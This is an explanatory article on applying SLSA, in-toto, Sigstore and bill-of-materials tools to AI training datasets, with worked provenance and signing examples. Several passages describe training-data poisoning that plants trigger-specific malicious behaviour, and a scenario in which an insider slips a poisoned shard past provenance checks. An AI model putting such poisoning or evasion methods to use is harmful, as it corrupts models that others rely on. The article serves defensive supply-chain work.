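# Applying software supply-chain security frameworks to training datasets

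## What do software supply-chain frameworks do, and why apply them to training data?

Software supply-chain security aims to protect a program on its way from the people who write it to the people who run it. Most programs combine code from several teams. Developers download libraries from public registries, a build service turns source code into an installable package, a registry distributes that package, and other developers build it into their own programs. Anyone who can tamper with the software at one of these steps can affect everyone who receives it afterwards. Over roughly the past decade, software makers have responded with specifications and tools that produce signed, machine-readable records of the steps, so that the recipient of a package can check what arrived, who made it and how.

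Google, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, and others now recommend keeping records for AI training datasets similar to those kept for software, because a model learns from its data, so anyone who can alter the data can, within limits, alter the model. How well the software tools work for datasets depends on what exactly they establish about software.

### The basic terms

Axios is a free JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. Developers install it from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and about 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. The package they download is an artifact, a fixed set of bits that someone can name and hash. SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), one of the main specifications for supply-chain security, applies the word to any immutable blob of data, so it can cover much more than software. A snapshot of a web page, meaning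 a copy stored at a particular time, is an artifact, but a live page that changes every hour is not.

Hashing an artifact means running it through a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any size into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. A SHA-256 digest has 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is a small library or fifty terabytes of text. If any bit of the input changes, so does the digest, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second input with the same digest. A developer who knows the correct digest can therefore detect any alteration by hashing the file she downloaded and comparing the two digests. But a digest doesn't identify who produced it, and an intruder who can replace the file on a server can often replace the digest next to it.

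A digital signature links a digest to a signer. The signer computes the signature over the digest with a private key, which she keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the result. If the check succeeds, the data has not changed since a holder of the private key signed it. But as SLSA's *Software attestations* points out, a bare signature conveys a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree on its meaning beforehand. It might mean "I made this" or "this is fit for release".

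An attestation is a signed statement in which an identified party makes an explicit claim about an artifact. The statement has a subject, which identifies the artifact by its digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. The signature covers both but establishes only who made the claim. The predicate can contain almost anything, from a test result to the exact command that built the package.

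The two kinds of content that matter most here are provenance and the bill of materials. Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and which process and inputs produced it. For an npm package such as axios, this includes the source repository and the automated workflow that built the package. A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what an artifact contains. For axios, it would list the other packages that axios pulls in, with their versions and licenses. According to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a bill of materials covers what is in an artifact, while signed provenance also covers how it was made.

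A matching digest does not show that a release is safe, as an attack on axios demonstrated. On March 31, 2026, an attacker hijacked an axios maintainer's npm account and published two malicious releases, which stayed up for about three hours. The account was genuine, and a downloaded file would have matched the digest the registry recorded for the attacker's upload. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that the registry's metadata linked the last good release to an automated build workflow on GitHub, but that the malicious release that followed it had no such link. That release also added a dependency that no axios code used and that installed a remote-access trojan. Comparing the two versions would have revealed both signs, but ordinary installation did not include that comparison, and developers who had not pinned an older version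 got the malicious one.

Six weeks later, attackers published 84 malicious package artifacts with valid provenance under the name of TanStack, another JavaScript project. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers had got their code to run inside the project's real build workflow, where it took the signing credential from memory. The provenance named the correct repository and workflow, but the build was not the one the project's developers had intended. A better isolated build platform, which the stricter of SLSA's levels require, would have blocked this route. SLSA's more general lesson is that provenance is evidence of what happened, and someone still needs a policy for deciding whether that was acceptable.

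### Two problems and five tools

The tools grew out of two problems, tampering and untracked dependencies. The standard example of tampering is SolarWinds, in which Russian foreign intelligence hid code in updates to the company's network-management product, Orion. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), citing the company, reports that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The standard example of untracked dependencies is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) found that many companies could not quickly find where they had the vulnerable code.

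The SolarWinds and Log4j incidents were different kinds of failure. SolarWinds customers knew they ran Orion, but the software they received was not what the company meant to ship. Signatures and provenance address this kind of failure. Log4j was exactly what its maintainers had released, but it sat inside thousands of other packages, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that it was sometimes twelve layers of dependencies down. Bills of materials address this second problem.

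Five names recur in both areas:

- SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that grades how trustworthy an artifact's provenance is.
- in-toto, a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, supplies the common format for attestations, the in-toto statement, which ties one or more digests to a typed claim.
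- Sigstore, also an OpenSSF project, is a free signing service that ties short-lived keys to login identities people already have and enters each signature in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes or removals.
- CycloneDX, which the OWASP Foundation maintains, is a bill-of-materials format with its roots in security work.
- SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, is the other main bill-of-materials format and began as a way to track software licenses.

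The last two are the formats widely used today, according to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued with seventeen partner agencies.

These frameworks can be combined. A build service can write SLSA provenance as an in-toto statement and sign it through Sigstore, and another in-toto statement can carry a bill of materials as its claim. In SLSA's own food analogy, the bill of materials is the ingredient label, and SLSA corresponds to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that give people a reason to believe the label. The analogy slightly overstates the assurance this provides. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, explains that a valid signature shows that a known signer produced the statement, but not that the statement is complete or true.

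### Training data as a dependency

A model consists largely of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the examples in its data. The training set is therefore an input to the model, much as a library is an input to a program. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare the training run to a software build. In their comparison, the datasets, the training framework and the code that defines the model's architecture correspond to the sources and dependencies, and the finished model corresponds to the package. Cleaning a raw dataset is also a build, one step earlier, and its package is the cleaned dataset.

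Datasets have the same two problems that led to software supply-chain frameworks. Someone may tamper with a dataset, and someone may lose track of one. Suppose researchers discover that a popular public dataset contains malicious records, or material whose license forbids commercial training. Every developer who has used the dataset, directly or inside a larger mixture, then has to work out which of their products contain it, much as companies did with Log4j. An ordinary software bill of materials may not list the dataset, because CISA's baseline allows it to leave out files that are not code. This is one reason for a separate AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, which inventories a system's models and datasets along with its software.

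The comparison with software is imperfect, partly because a bad dataset is harder to fix. A company with a vulnerable copy of Log4j can install a patched version and rebuild. Once a model has been trained on a bad dataset, the data's influence is spread through the weights, and the dependable remedy is to train again without it. Training is expensive, and engineers cannot read a large model's weights to see what the data did to them. Good records are therefore more valuable here than in ordinary software. Chaudhuri and colleagues make this argument about an attack on a training platform, where provenance would let a developer quickly identify the models that need analysis and retraining.

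The records are also harder to produce for datasets than for code. Programmers keep code in version-control systems that log every change, and colleagues often review changes before they go in. Datasets get cleaned, copied and extended, often without a new version number, and they are too large for people to review reliably after each transformation. Training itself is often a series of improvised steps across several systems, with no central configuration. A developer may even add new data to a run that is already under way. Many data pipelines lack the order that a build service needs to generate provenance automatically.

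Signing a dataset is different from signing a model. A signature on a model lets a recipient check that the weights are the ones the signer released, but it doesn't identify the data used to train them. If a dataset snapshot is signed, a recipient can check that its records are unchanged, but not whether a particular model was trained on them. To connect the two, someone has to attest to the training run and include the digests of both the training data and the resulting model.

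### Where data can be altered

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance released in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and seven other national agencies, distinguishes two effects. The model's performance may degrade or become biased overall, or the model may respond in an unintended or malicious way to one specific feature of the data. The second effect is harder to notice because the model can pass ordinary tests if none of them includes that feature. In a case study, the agencies state that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but they name no victim or dataset in it.

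An attacker can tamper with training data at three points. The earliest is the source, where the attacker can edit a web page or upload mislabeled pictures to a photo site, then wait for a dataset maker to collect them. The software counterpart is malicious source code from a contributor. SLSA treats source code that people wrote or reviewed as the start of the supply chain and traces nothing further back. That is sensible for a project whose maintainers read what they merge, but nobody reads a web-scale dataset that way, so an attacker can still do a lot at the point where software provenance stops.

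The next opportunity comes during collection and processing. Developers usually remove duplicates, filter out poor records, convert formats and add labels, and sometimes they add synthetic examples from another model. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention deliberate mislabeling by people and bugs in labeling software, which may do the same damage to the model. The nearest software parallel is SolarWinds, where attackers changed the product while the company was building it. Each transformation also produces a new artifact with a new digest, so the digest of the raw data can't be used to check the cleaned version, and some record has to connect the two. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the history of transformations alone lineage, and reserve provenance for a fuller record that includes the infrastructure and cryptographic signatures for inputs and outputs.

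Once a dataset is finished, it sits in storage or on a public hub, where an attacker can alter it by breaking into the hub or by uploading a doctored copy with stolen credentials. Software supply-chain tools need the least adjustment for this part of the problem, because the finished dataset is a fixed set of bits. Its maker can sign a manifest that lists every file or record with its digest. A recipient who checks the signature and the digests will detect a swapped file, unless the attacker can also sign as the maker.

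The order of the three points matters because a digest protects data only from the moment someone computes it. If a publisher hashes and signs a dataset on the day of release, any problems introduced at the source or during processing are already in the signed data. NCSC-NZ likewise warns that checksums, hashes and signatures verify data against its source but do not reveal changes made before publication. Covering the processing stage requires attestations at each step of the pipeline. Covering the source would require evidence from the people who made the original content, most of whom have never heard of the dataset.

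For each point at which someone could alter a dataset, we need to know what anyone can attest about the data there, what that attestation proves, and who actually produces such records for datasets or checks them before training. The second question matters because TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations.

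## Can a data pipeline be attested like a software build?

A job that cleans text for training reads files, runs code on them and writes new files, much as a compiler does. A developer can write valid SLSA provenance for such a job without any change to the specification. How useful that provenance is depends on whether the platform that signs it tracked every input the job read, and whether there is evidence of where the earliest input came from. Data pipelines tend to do worse than software builds on both counts.

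### SLSA's levels and build model

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has two tracks. The Build track grades records of how someone made an artifact. The Source track, which is new in this version, grades how a project controls changes to its source. The Build track runs from Level 0 to Level 3:

| Level | What it demands | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | The build platform automatically writes provenance that identifies the output by its digest and describes the process. The provenance may be unsigned and incomplete. | Honest mistakes, such as a release from a commit that isn't in the official repository. Anyone can forge the record. |
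| 2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, not on someone's own workstation, and the platform itself writes and signs the provenance. | Tampering after the build. It also deters people who would face legal or financial trouble for forging a record. |
| 3 | The platform isolates each run from every other run and keeps its signing key out of reach of the steps that users define. | Tampering during the build by insiders, by other users of the platform or by someone with stolen credentials. |

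Level 3 doesn't protect against the people who run the platform. An administrator with access to the signing key can forge any attestation, so each verifier has to decide which platforms to trust, and up to what level. SLSA's maintainers accept this because once someone has done the slow, expensive work of assessing a platform, a program can check the platform's signatures on any number of artifacts.

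In SLSA's model, a build runs on a shared platform. A user, called the tenant and treated as untrusted, starts the build by passing in external parameters, such as a repository and branch name. The platform's control plane, which tenants can't modify, reads the parameters, fetches initial dependencies and sets up an environment. The tenant's build steps then run in that environment and may download more dependencies. At Level 2 and above, the control plane then produces signed provenance for the whole run.

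External parameters are literal values, while dependencies are artifacts. For example, a branch name is a parameter, and the commit it pointed to when the job ran is a dependency, with a digest. The distinction matters for data because people usually ask for "the August crawl" rather than a list of digests, and that name alone doesn't determine what the job read.

SLSA's glossary states that the specification "can be used for any artifact" and gives a directory of files as one example. SLSA defines a build as a process that transforms a set of input artifacts into a set of output artifacts. Text filtering, deduplication, format conversion and labeling all fit this definition.

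### A worked example

Suppose a lab has split a collection of web text into three files, or shards. A job drops documents under 50 words and documents that a small classifier judges not to be in English, removes near-duplicates, and writes what remains to two new shards. The lab keeps the job's code in a git repository, together with a configuration file that sets the 50-word limit and the threshold for calling two documents duplicates. The in-toto statement for one run could look like this, with identifiers and digests shortened:

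```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "clean-00.jsonl", "digest": { "sha256": "5d41..." } },
    { "name": "clean-01.jsonl", "digest": { "sha256": "a7c3..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "filter-and-dedup v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "lab/text-pipeline",
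        "ref": "refs/tags/v3.2",
        "config": "english-web.yaml",
        "input": "raw-text/2026-08"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "lab/text-pipeline@refs/tags/v3.2",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "7b1e..." } },
        { "uri": "raw-text/2026-08/raw-00.jsonl",
          "digest": { "sha256": "c09a..." } },
        { "uri": "raw-text/2026-08/raw-01.jsonl",
          "digest": { "sha256": "18f2..." } },
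        { "uri": "raw-text/2026-08/raw-02.jsonl",
          "digest": { "sha256": "b35d..." } },
        { "uri": "models/language-classifier",
          "digest": { "sha256": "e6b8..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "lab-data-platform/isolated" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-48213",
        "startedOn": "2026-09-03T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-09-03T19:40:00Z"
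      }
    }
  }
}
```

An outer envelope holds this statement together with the platform's signature over it. The verifier might be another team at the lab that is about to train a model on the cleaned shards. Before it looks at any dataset, the team draws up a list of the platforms it trusts, with each platform's signing key, its identity and the highest SLSA level the team will credit it with. It checks the signature on the envelope against that list and then works through the fields:

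| Field | What it records here | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The digests of the two cleaned shards | That the files in hand have these digests. If they don't, the provenance is about some other files. |
| `predicateType` | That the claim is SLSA provenance | That it is this kind of claim and not, say, a test result. |
| `builder.id` | The lab's data platform, in its isolated mode | That the key on the envelope may sign for this builder, and what level the builder has earned. A less secure mode needs a different identity. |
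| `buildType` | The template for this sort of job | That it is the expected template, because the template defines what the parameters mean. |
| `externalParameters` | The repository, tag, configuration file and input folder | That every value is an expected one. An unfamiliar parameter should make the check fail. |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The exact commit, the raw shards and the classifier | Optionally, that each digest is on an approved list or has an attestation of its own. |
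| `metadata` | The run's number and times | Nothing. These help someone find the logs after an incident. |

These checks catch some attacks well. If an intruder edits `clean-01.jsonl` in storage, its digest no longer matches the one recorded in the subject. An employee might instead run the job from a private copy of the repository, with a filter that lets through any document containing a certain phrase. The repository parameter would then have an unexpected value, and the team would reject the output. On a Level 3 platform, the employee can't easily change that value in the provenance, because the control plane generates or verifies it.

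But the employee could instead leave the code alone and add a fourth file, full of poisoned documents, to the `raw-text/2026-08` folder before the run. All four external parameters would have their usual values, so only the list of resolved dependencies could reveal the extra file. That list is the weakest part of the record. Under SLSA, its completeness is "best effort" at every current level, a Level 2 platform may let the tenant's own steps fill it in, and verifiers don't have to check it.

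These priorities are reasonable for software. The main input to a software build is the project's own repository, which appears among the parameters, so a verifier who confirms the repository has confirmed most of what matters. But a data job may have only a few hundred lines of code, and nearly everything valuable or dangerous enters through its dependencies.

The lab can close much of this gap by changing what it passes in. If the input parameter is the digest of a manifest instead of the name of a folder, then adding a fourth shard means a new manifest, a new digest and a parameter value that the team doesn't recognize. Level 3 platforms have to record every external parameter, so the set of inputs moves from the weakest field to one of the strongest. The platform must still stop the job from reading files outside the manifest. (A real collection has thousands of shards, so the subject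 would probably be a single digest over a manifest too, and there are several ways to compute one.)

Someone also has to decide which manifest is right. A common approach for software is to accept a package's first release and then compare each new release's provenance with the last. This works because a package's official repository rarely changes, so a change is suspicious. But a dataset's inputs usually change with every release, since new inputs are often the reason for the release. The training team therefore needs a separate approval for each new manifest, which SLSA provenance doesn't supply.

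### Where the chain begins

Each raw shard in the example should have its own provenance, and so should its inputs. SLSA's chain ends at a source, which is something people wrote or reviewed. SLSA treats any other build input as a dependency, which is always the output of an earlier build. A shard of crawled text would therefore be the output of a build, in this case the crawl.

The crawl's inputs are live web pages, which aren't artifacts, so the definitions don't cover them. A person may have written a page, but the lab usually has no evidence of who did, or of whether anyone altered it before the crawler arrived. So the chain stops at the crawl without reaching anything the lab can show to be a source. The lab could still usefully record provenance for the crawl itself, including the crawler's code, its list of starting addresses and the digests of the files it wrote. A later reader could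 then establish when the text entered the lab's storage and whether anyone had changed it since.

Some datasets do begin with a proper source. If contractors write ten thousand questions and answers for fine-tuning a model, and the lab keeps them in git, then SLSA's Source track applies with little strain. It has four levels:

- At Level 1, the project keeps its source in a version-control system, where every revision has a fixed identifier.
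- At Level 2, the history is continuous and nobody can rewrite it, and the hosting platform issues an attestation for each new revision, recording who made the change and when.
- At Level 3, the platform also enforces the project's own rules on its protected branches, for instance that every change must pass certain tests.
- At Level 4, two trusted people have to review every change.

Level 4 would make it harder for one contractor to slip in a batch of bad answers, but this depends on the second reviewer reading the batch. The Source track requires the platform to display changes to plain text readably, and recommends something similar for images and other formats. A platform could do that for a change of two hundred million documents, but no reviewer could read it all.

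Large datasets also run into trouble at the lower levels, because tools for versioning them lag behind those for code. This was still true according to *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), a Google Cloud security adviser's summary of Google's 2024 white paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues separate datasets that someone imports, cleans and stores at intervals from those that grow continuously, such as search logs. They write that signatures and provenance tools suit the periodic snapshots "quite nicely", but that a continuously written log may need something more specialized. A lab could take a snapshot of such a log before each training run and attest that, though it would have to store another copy.

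Deletion also causes problems. The Source track forbids rewriting history except to meet legal or privacy requirements, and according to SLSA, even these rewrites can break things downstream. In git, each revision's identifier depends on the revisions before it, so removing one changes the identifier of every later one. A software project may never need to do this, but the maker of a dataset containing personal or copyrighted material may get removal requests regularly. Each removal from the history leaves older provenance pointing at revisions that no longer exist in the official copy.

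### Seeing every input

The fourth shard in the example shows that the attestation depends heavily on what the platform can observe of the job. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to capture what a job reads and writes, and the extra shard is a convenient test of all three.

With explicit logging, the libraries that jobs use to load data and save models record each file they handle. The log would include the extra shard if the job opened it through such a library, but not if a worker fetched it with a plain web request. According to Google's paper, this is the main difficulty, since datasets and models can be read and written in so many ways. The logging code may also run among the tenant's own steps, where a dishonest tenant could change it.

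Log harvesting relies on low-level infrastructure logs that record every file access, whichever library made it. These logs would record the extra shard, and the employee who planted it would find it harder to remove the entry. They would also record many temporary files and repeated reads, and it is often hard to connect entries to particular datasets and models accurately.

With an execution sandbox, a job declares its inputs and outputs in a manifest before it runs. The sandbox blocks access to anything else and records what the job uses. The job can therefore read the extra shard only if it is listed in the manifest, where a verifier can see it. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat this as the ideal, but it requires the organization to make every team run its jobs inside the sandbox.

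A sandbox is realistic for the filtering job, which has a script, a known set of inputs and a definite end. Google (2023) pointed out that machine-learning pipelines that don't need GPUs or TPUs, the specialized chips used to train large models, can run on build services that already support SLSA, such as GitHub Actions and Google Cloud Build. Much text filtering doesn't need these chips, so a small dataset could get signed provenance with tools that software developers already have. Filtering fifty terabytes, however, requires a cluster, and whoever runs the cluster has to harden it.

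Training runs fit SLSA much less well than filtering jobs do. If a developer adds data during a run, SLSA counts the addition as an external parameter. Level 3 provenance must include every external parameter, but this one arrives after the control plane has finished reading them. The specialized chips used for training also make the usual sandboxing techniques harder to apply. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that high assurance for models would require custom, reusable training programs that run outside the control of the person who starts the job. They thought full sandboxing of training would be difficult and costly, and were exploring harvested logs as a supplement. Research systems such as Atlas instead use trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor that can sign a report of what ran inside them.

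An incomplete list of inputs also undermines other checks that rely on it. Suppose the lab scans its raw shards for poisoning in August and reuses the result in September because the recorded inputs haven't changed. If the list left out a file, the September run may have used data that nobody scanned. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), which replays 714 public pipelines that use the tool Data Version Control, warns about this kind of reuse. Software developers have long skipped rebuilding or retesting whatever hasn't changed, but this is safe only when the dependency information is complete, and the paper notes that this information is often wrong.

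The first draft of SLSA had a fourth build level aimed at this problem. It required a fixed set of inputs, a complete list of them in the provenance, and a hermetic build, meaning one that uses only declared inputs. It also called for reproducible builds, so that a second platform could repeat the build and confirm the result. The current version has no such level, and the maintainers list these requirements only as candidates for a future one. A data pipeline that meets the current Level 3 therefore has strong protection for its signing key and parameters, but its provenance isn't guaranteed to list all the data it used.

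### Google's mapping and what followed

The 2023 post already described training as a build and training data as a dependency. The white paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues was the first full mapping, covering data processing as well as training. It drew on Binary Authorization for Borg, a system Google had run internally for years. The system allows a program onto Google's production machines only if several people have reviewed its code and an approved platform has built it. Google published a version for other organizations in 2021 as SLSA.

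In 2024 Google was further along in attesting models than datasets. It was adopting SLSA's format to sign provenance for its models, which ties each model to the service account that trained it (an identity that belongs to an application rather than a person). If an insider overwrote a model's weights, the model would then fail the signature check. For datasets, Google kept a catalog that recorded each version's unique identifier, owner, location and SHA-256 hash, among other details. The paper states that data provenance did "not convey the supply chain integrity of data" at that point, and that Google was still investigating dataset signing. It recommends storing each transformed dataset separately, with its own provenance document that links to the original, as in the worked example above.

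They also left open how much detail the provenance should contain. It could give only a dataset's name or address, or it could include a cryptographic commitment to every record. Committing to every record would let someone check later whether a particular document had gone into training, but the provenance would be larger and take more work to produce.

Google's statements have grown more cautious. In 2023 Google wrote that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, though it would need more work on describing dependencies such as datasets. The 2024 paper raised the questions of whether SLSA should have extra fields for data and whether datasets should be signed at all. By October 2025, Chuvakin was advising security teams against carrying over their software risk models unchanged, and he still left open whether the right level of detail was dataset names or individual data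 points. His article contains no new results on signing datasets. The basic mapping has held up, but Google has not yet publicly explained how to apply it to data.

### A level applies to one stage only

Real pipelines have several stages. Suppose a researcher extracts text from a crawl on her own workstation, the platform in the example deduplicates it, and a third job mixes it with other datasets. The extraction has no provenance, so it is at Level 0. The other two jobs can still reach Level 3, and the final mixture can truthfully carry a Level 3 label even though anyone with access to the workstation could have changed the text.

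SLSA's maintainers deliberately let a build reach a level even if its dependencies have not. Otherwise, nobody could claim a level until everyone upstream had, and work would have to begin at the far end of the supply chain, which the maintainers regard as "the least risky component". That may be right for software, where the far end is something like the compiler that built the compiler. In a pipeline that starts with crawled text, however, the far end is the one place where complete strangers can write to the data. Letting people put off securing it is therefore riskier for data than for code.

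SLSA does have a way to expose the weak stage. A trusted party can check a whole chain of provenance and issue a verification summary, a signed statement that gives the final artifact's level and the number of dependencies found at each level. In the example, the summary would list a dependency at Level 0. The summary also lets a producer keep the underlying records private, which could appeal to AI companies that don't want to reveal where their data comes from, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever did the checking.

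### Deciding what to let in

Provenance only has an effect if someone rejects a dataset because of it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes automating that rejection with a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that every outside model, dataset or software package must pass before it enters an organization's training or deployment systems. The gate checks the artifact's format, verifies any Sigstore signatures and in-toto attestations, and scans for malicious code. It then allows the artifact, blocks it or quarantines it for human review, and writes an audit record in every case.

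The gate checks claims that include data lineage, meaning the identifiers and versions or digests of the datasets used in a training run and the rules for sampling from them. As in SLSA provenance for a model, this information is bound to the digest of the run's output. It records which datasets someone says went into the model, but it is not a signature on those datasets.

The gate can also admit artifacts that have no attestation. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed provenance will usually exist. When it is missing, the gate falls back on scanning and safe loading, and quarantines the artifact if the remaining evidence is insufficient. For datasets, this could mean quarantining many of them or granting many exceptions.

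Nobody has yet shown how well the gate works. The proposal is a four-page position paper that plans an evaluation but reports no measurements. The evaluation would test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files from a model hub, and models with hidden backdoors, recording which checks fire, how much delay they add, and how often they flag harmless artifacts. None of these scenarios involves a poisoned dataset, and the planned scans look for dangerous code, which a file of misleading text doesn't contain. Even a successful evaluation therefore wouldn't show how well the gate works on training data.

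SLSA has no track for data or AI. In November 2026, the working draft of SLSA's *Tracks* listed four: Build, Source, Dependency, and Build Environment, which is about detecting tampering with the machines that run builds. The Dependency track is the most relevant to datasets. Google's white paper mentioned work on it and the Source track in 2024. The Source track has since joined the specification, but SLSA's *Dependency Track* is still a working draft that its editors may change or discard at any time.

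Most upstream producers publish no attestations, which is also a problem for dataset users, so the draft calls for the organization that takes in a dependency to write one. An ingestion platform records what each outside artifact is, where it came from and when it arrived. At Level 1 ("Inventoried") this record may be unsigned. At Level 2 ("Controlled") dependencies have to come in through the platform, which verifies each one's digest and signs the record. At Level 3 ("Screened") the platform also blocks every other way in, looks for attestations from the original producer and keeps its signing key away from any code in the dependency. The platform has to disclose which admission policies it applied, but SLSA doesn't prescribe any.

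A lab could use this for a dataset from a public hub. The record might show that the lab fetched a given revision on a given day, that the digest matched, that the publisher had not signed it, and that it passed the lab's license policy. If someone later found poison in that revision, the lab would know whether it had the affected copy. The draft's definition of a dependency covers any blob with a digest that a build can take in, which would include a dataset, but its stated scope mentions only software artifacts. Some of the Level 3 protection would also be irrelevant to plain text, because it guards against dependencies that run code and steal credentials during ingestion, while poisoned text does its harm later, in training.

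Crawled pages don't fit the draft at all. SLSA's *Dependency Provenance*, which sets out the record's fields, requires every entry to have an upstream registry, a package name and a version. From Level 2, each entry must also have the digest of the artifact as its publisher released it, and a successful check against an expected value. A web page normally has no registry entry or version number, and its author publishes no digest for a crawler to check.

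## How is a dataset signed?

Signing a dataset uses the same cryptography as signing a software package. The harder part is deciding which bytes make up the dataset and how finely to divide it, because those decisions determine what anyone can check later.

### From a folder to a manifest

Suppose the lab from the earlier example wants to publish its two cleaned shards. It first copies them to a folder that no job writes to any more, so that the bytes stay fixed, and removes anything that isn't part of the dataset. For example, Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a walkthrough for models, tells the reader to delete git's hidden history folder before signing. Otherwise the tool would include that folder, and the check would fail for anyone who received the files without it.

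The lab also needs a canonical form, meaning one agreed way of writing the data down, so that everyone who starts from the same data gets the same digests. This is easy if the lab hashes whole files. Their bytes are already fixed, and only the manifest needs a rule, such as sorting the entries by file path. If the lab hashes individual records, it needs a rule for those too:

```json
{"id": 7, "text": "café"}
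{"text":"caf\u00e9","id":7}
```

Two lines of JSON can parse to the same record but have different digests, because they differ in key order, spacing or how special characters are written. A canonical JSON rule fixes all three, so both lines become the same bytes before hashing.

The lab faces a similar choice with compressed data. Repacking a shard with different settings changes the compressed file but not the text inside. Hashing the stored file is simple, but it makes harmless repacking look like tampering. Hashing the unpacked content avoids that problem, but every recipient then has to run a decompressor on data they haven't verified yet. Hashing unpacked content is harder still for photographs, because two JPEG decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same file.

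Croissant, a metadata format from the industry consortium MLCommons, could supply part of a canonical form. A Croissant file is a JSON description of a dataset. It lists the dataset's files, with a place for each one's SHA-256 digest, and describes how to extract records and fields from them. Two people could use it to agree that a record consists of certain columns, even if one has the data as CSV and the other as Parquet.

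But Croissant doesn't specify how to write a record as bytes. Someone would still have to decide whether a measurement becomes `7`, `7.0` or `7.00` before hashing. The Croissant file is JSON, so it needs a canonical form too. If a publisher describes a group of files by a filename pattern, a signature on the description wouldn't cover their contents unless the files are in an archive with its own digest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) considers SPDX and two other possible manifest formats for models, but not Croissant.

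With the bytes settled, the lab hashes each shard and writes the manifest:

```
clean-00.jsonl   sha256: 5d41...
clean-01.jsonl   sha256: a7c3...
```

The signature covers this list as a whole. If each shard were signed separately, an attacker could pair this month's first shard with last month's second, and both signatures would still be valid. Red Hat raises this objection to per-file signing of models. It also explains that a single digest over everything is awkward because a small change to one file means hashing and signing the entire collection again.

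The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, suggests a single digest for small models, one per file for larger models, and digests for parts of extremely large files. With separate digests, a computer can hash files in parallel and a recipient can check only the files she uses. The group also suggests computing a root hash over the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the whole collection by one digest. For a dataset, the lab could pass this root hash to its next job as an input parameter, as described above.

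### Signing with a login

The lab could sign the manifest with a private key that it keeps for years. It would then have to protect the key from theft, get the matching public key to every recipient, and find a way to warn them all if the key leaked. Sigstore's "keyless" signing avoids most of this. It does use a key, but only once. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process:

1. Sigstore's client software creates a new key pair on the lab's machine.
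2. An employee logs in with an existing account, and the login provider issues a token that identifies her. An automated job can use the identity of its own service or workflow.
3. The client sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity.
4. The client signs the manifest and discards the private key.
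5. The client sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.

To verify the dataset, a recipient needs the data, the manifest, and a bundle containing the signature, certificate and log proof. Her software checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, the certificate against Sigstore's root certificate, and the log proof. It also compares the identity in the certificate with the one she expects, which she has to know beforehand. Without this comparison, she could accept a doctored dataset, because anyone with an account can sign one under their own name. Finally, the software hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

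The certificate lasts only ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, but someone may check the dataset years later and will need evidence that the lab signed it during those ten minutes. In the current version of the log, the client gets a signed timestamp from a separate service to provide that evidence. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* also warns that this version doesn't store attestations, so signers have to keep them with their artifacts. A lab that loses the manifest can't recover it from the log entry.

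This design moves the risk from the key to the login. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as proof that the requester owns the identity. An attacker who hijacks an employee's account, as happened with the axios maintainer's npm account, can therefore obtain a genuine certificate. Fulcio has to publish every certificate in a public log, where the real owner can discover one she didn't request, but only if somebody is watching the log. A lab that doesn't want its employees' email addresses published can run its own Sigstore service or use an ordinary key.

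### What OpenSSF's specification covers

OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, is a file format for storing this kind of signature on a collection of files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it in June 2025, two months after the release of version 1.0 of the accompanying software. The format has three layers:

- The innermost layer is an in-toto statement. Its subject is the manifest.
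- An envelope around the statement adds the signature, as with SLSA provenance.
- A Sigstore bundle around the envelope adds whatever a recipient needs to check it, such as the certificate and the log proof.

OMS puts the signature in a separate file that is distributed with the model, so signing doesn't change the model. It works with Sigstore's keyless flow, ordinary keys, and certificates from a company's own certificate authority. In Red Hat's walkthrough, the user signs a small IBM language model, verifies it, deletes the model's configuration file and verifies the model again. The second verification fails, although the weights haven't changed.

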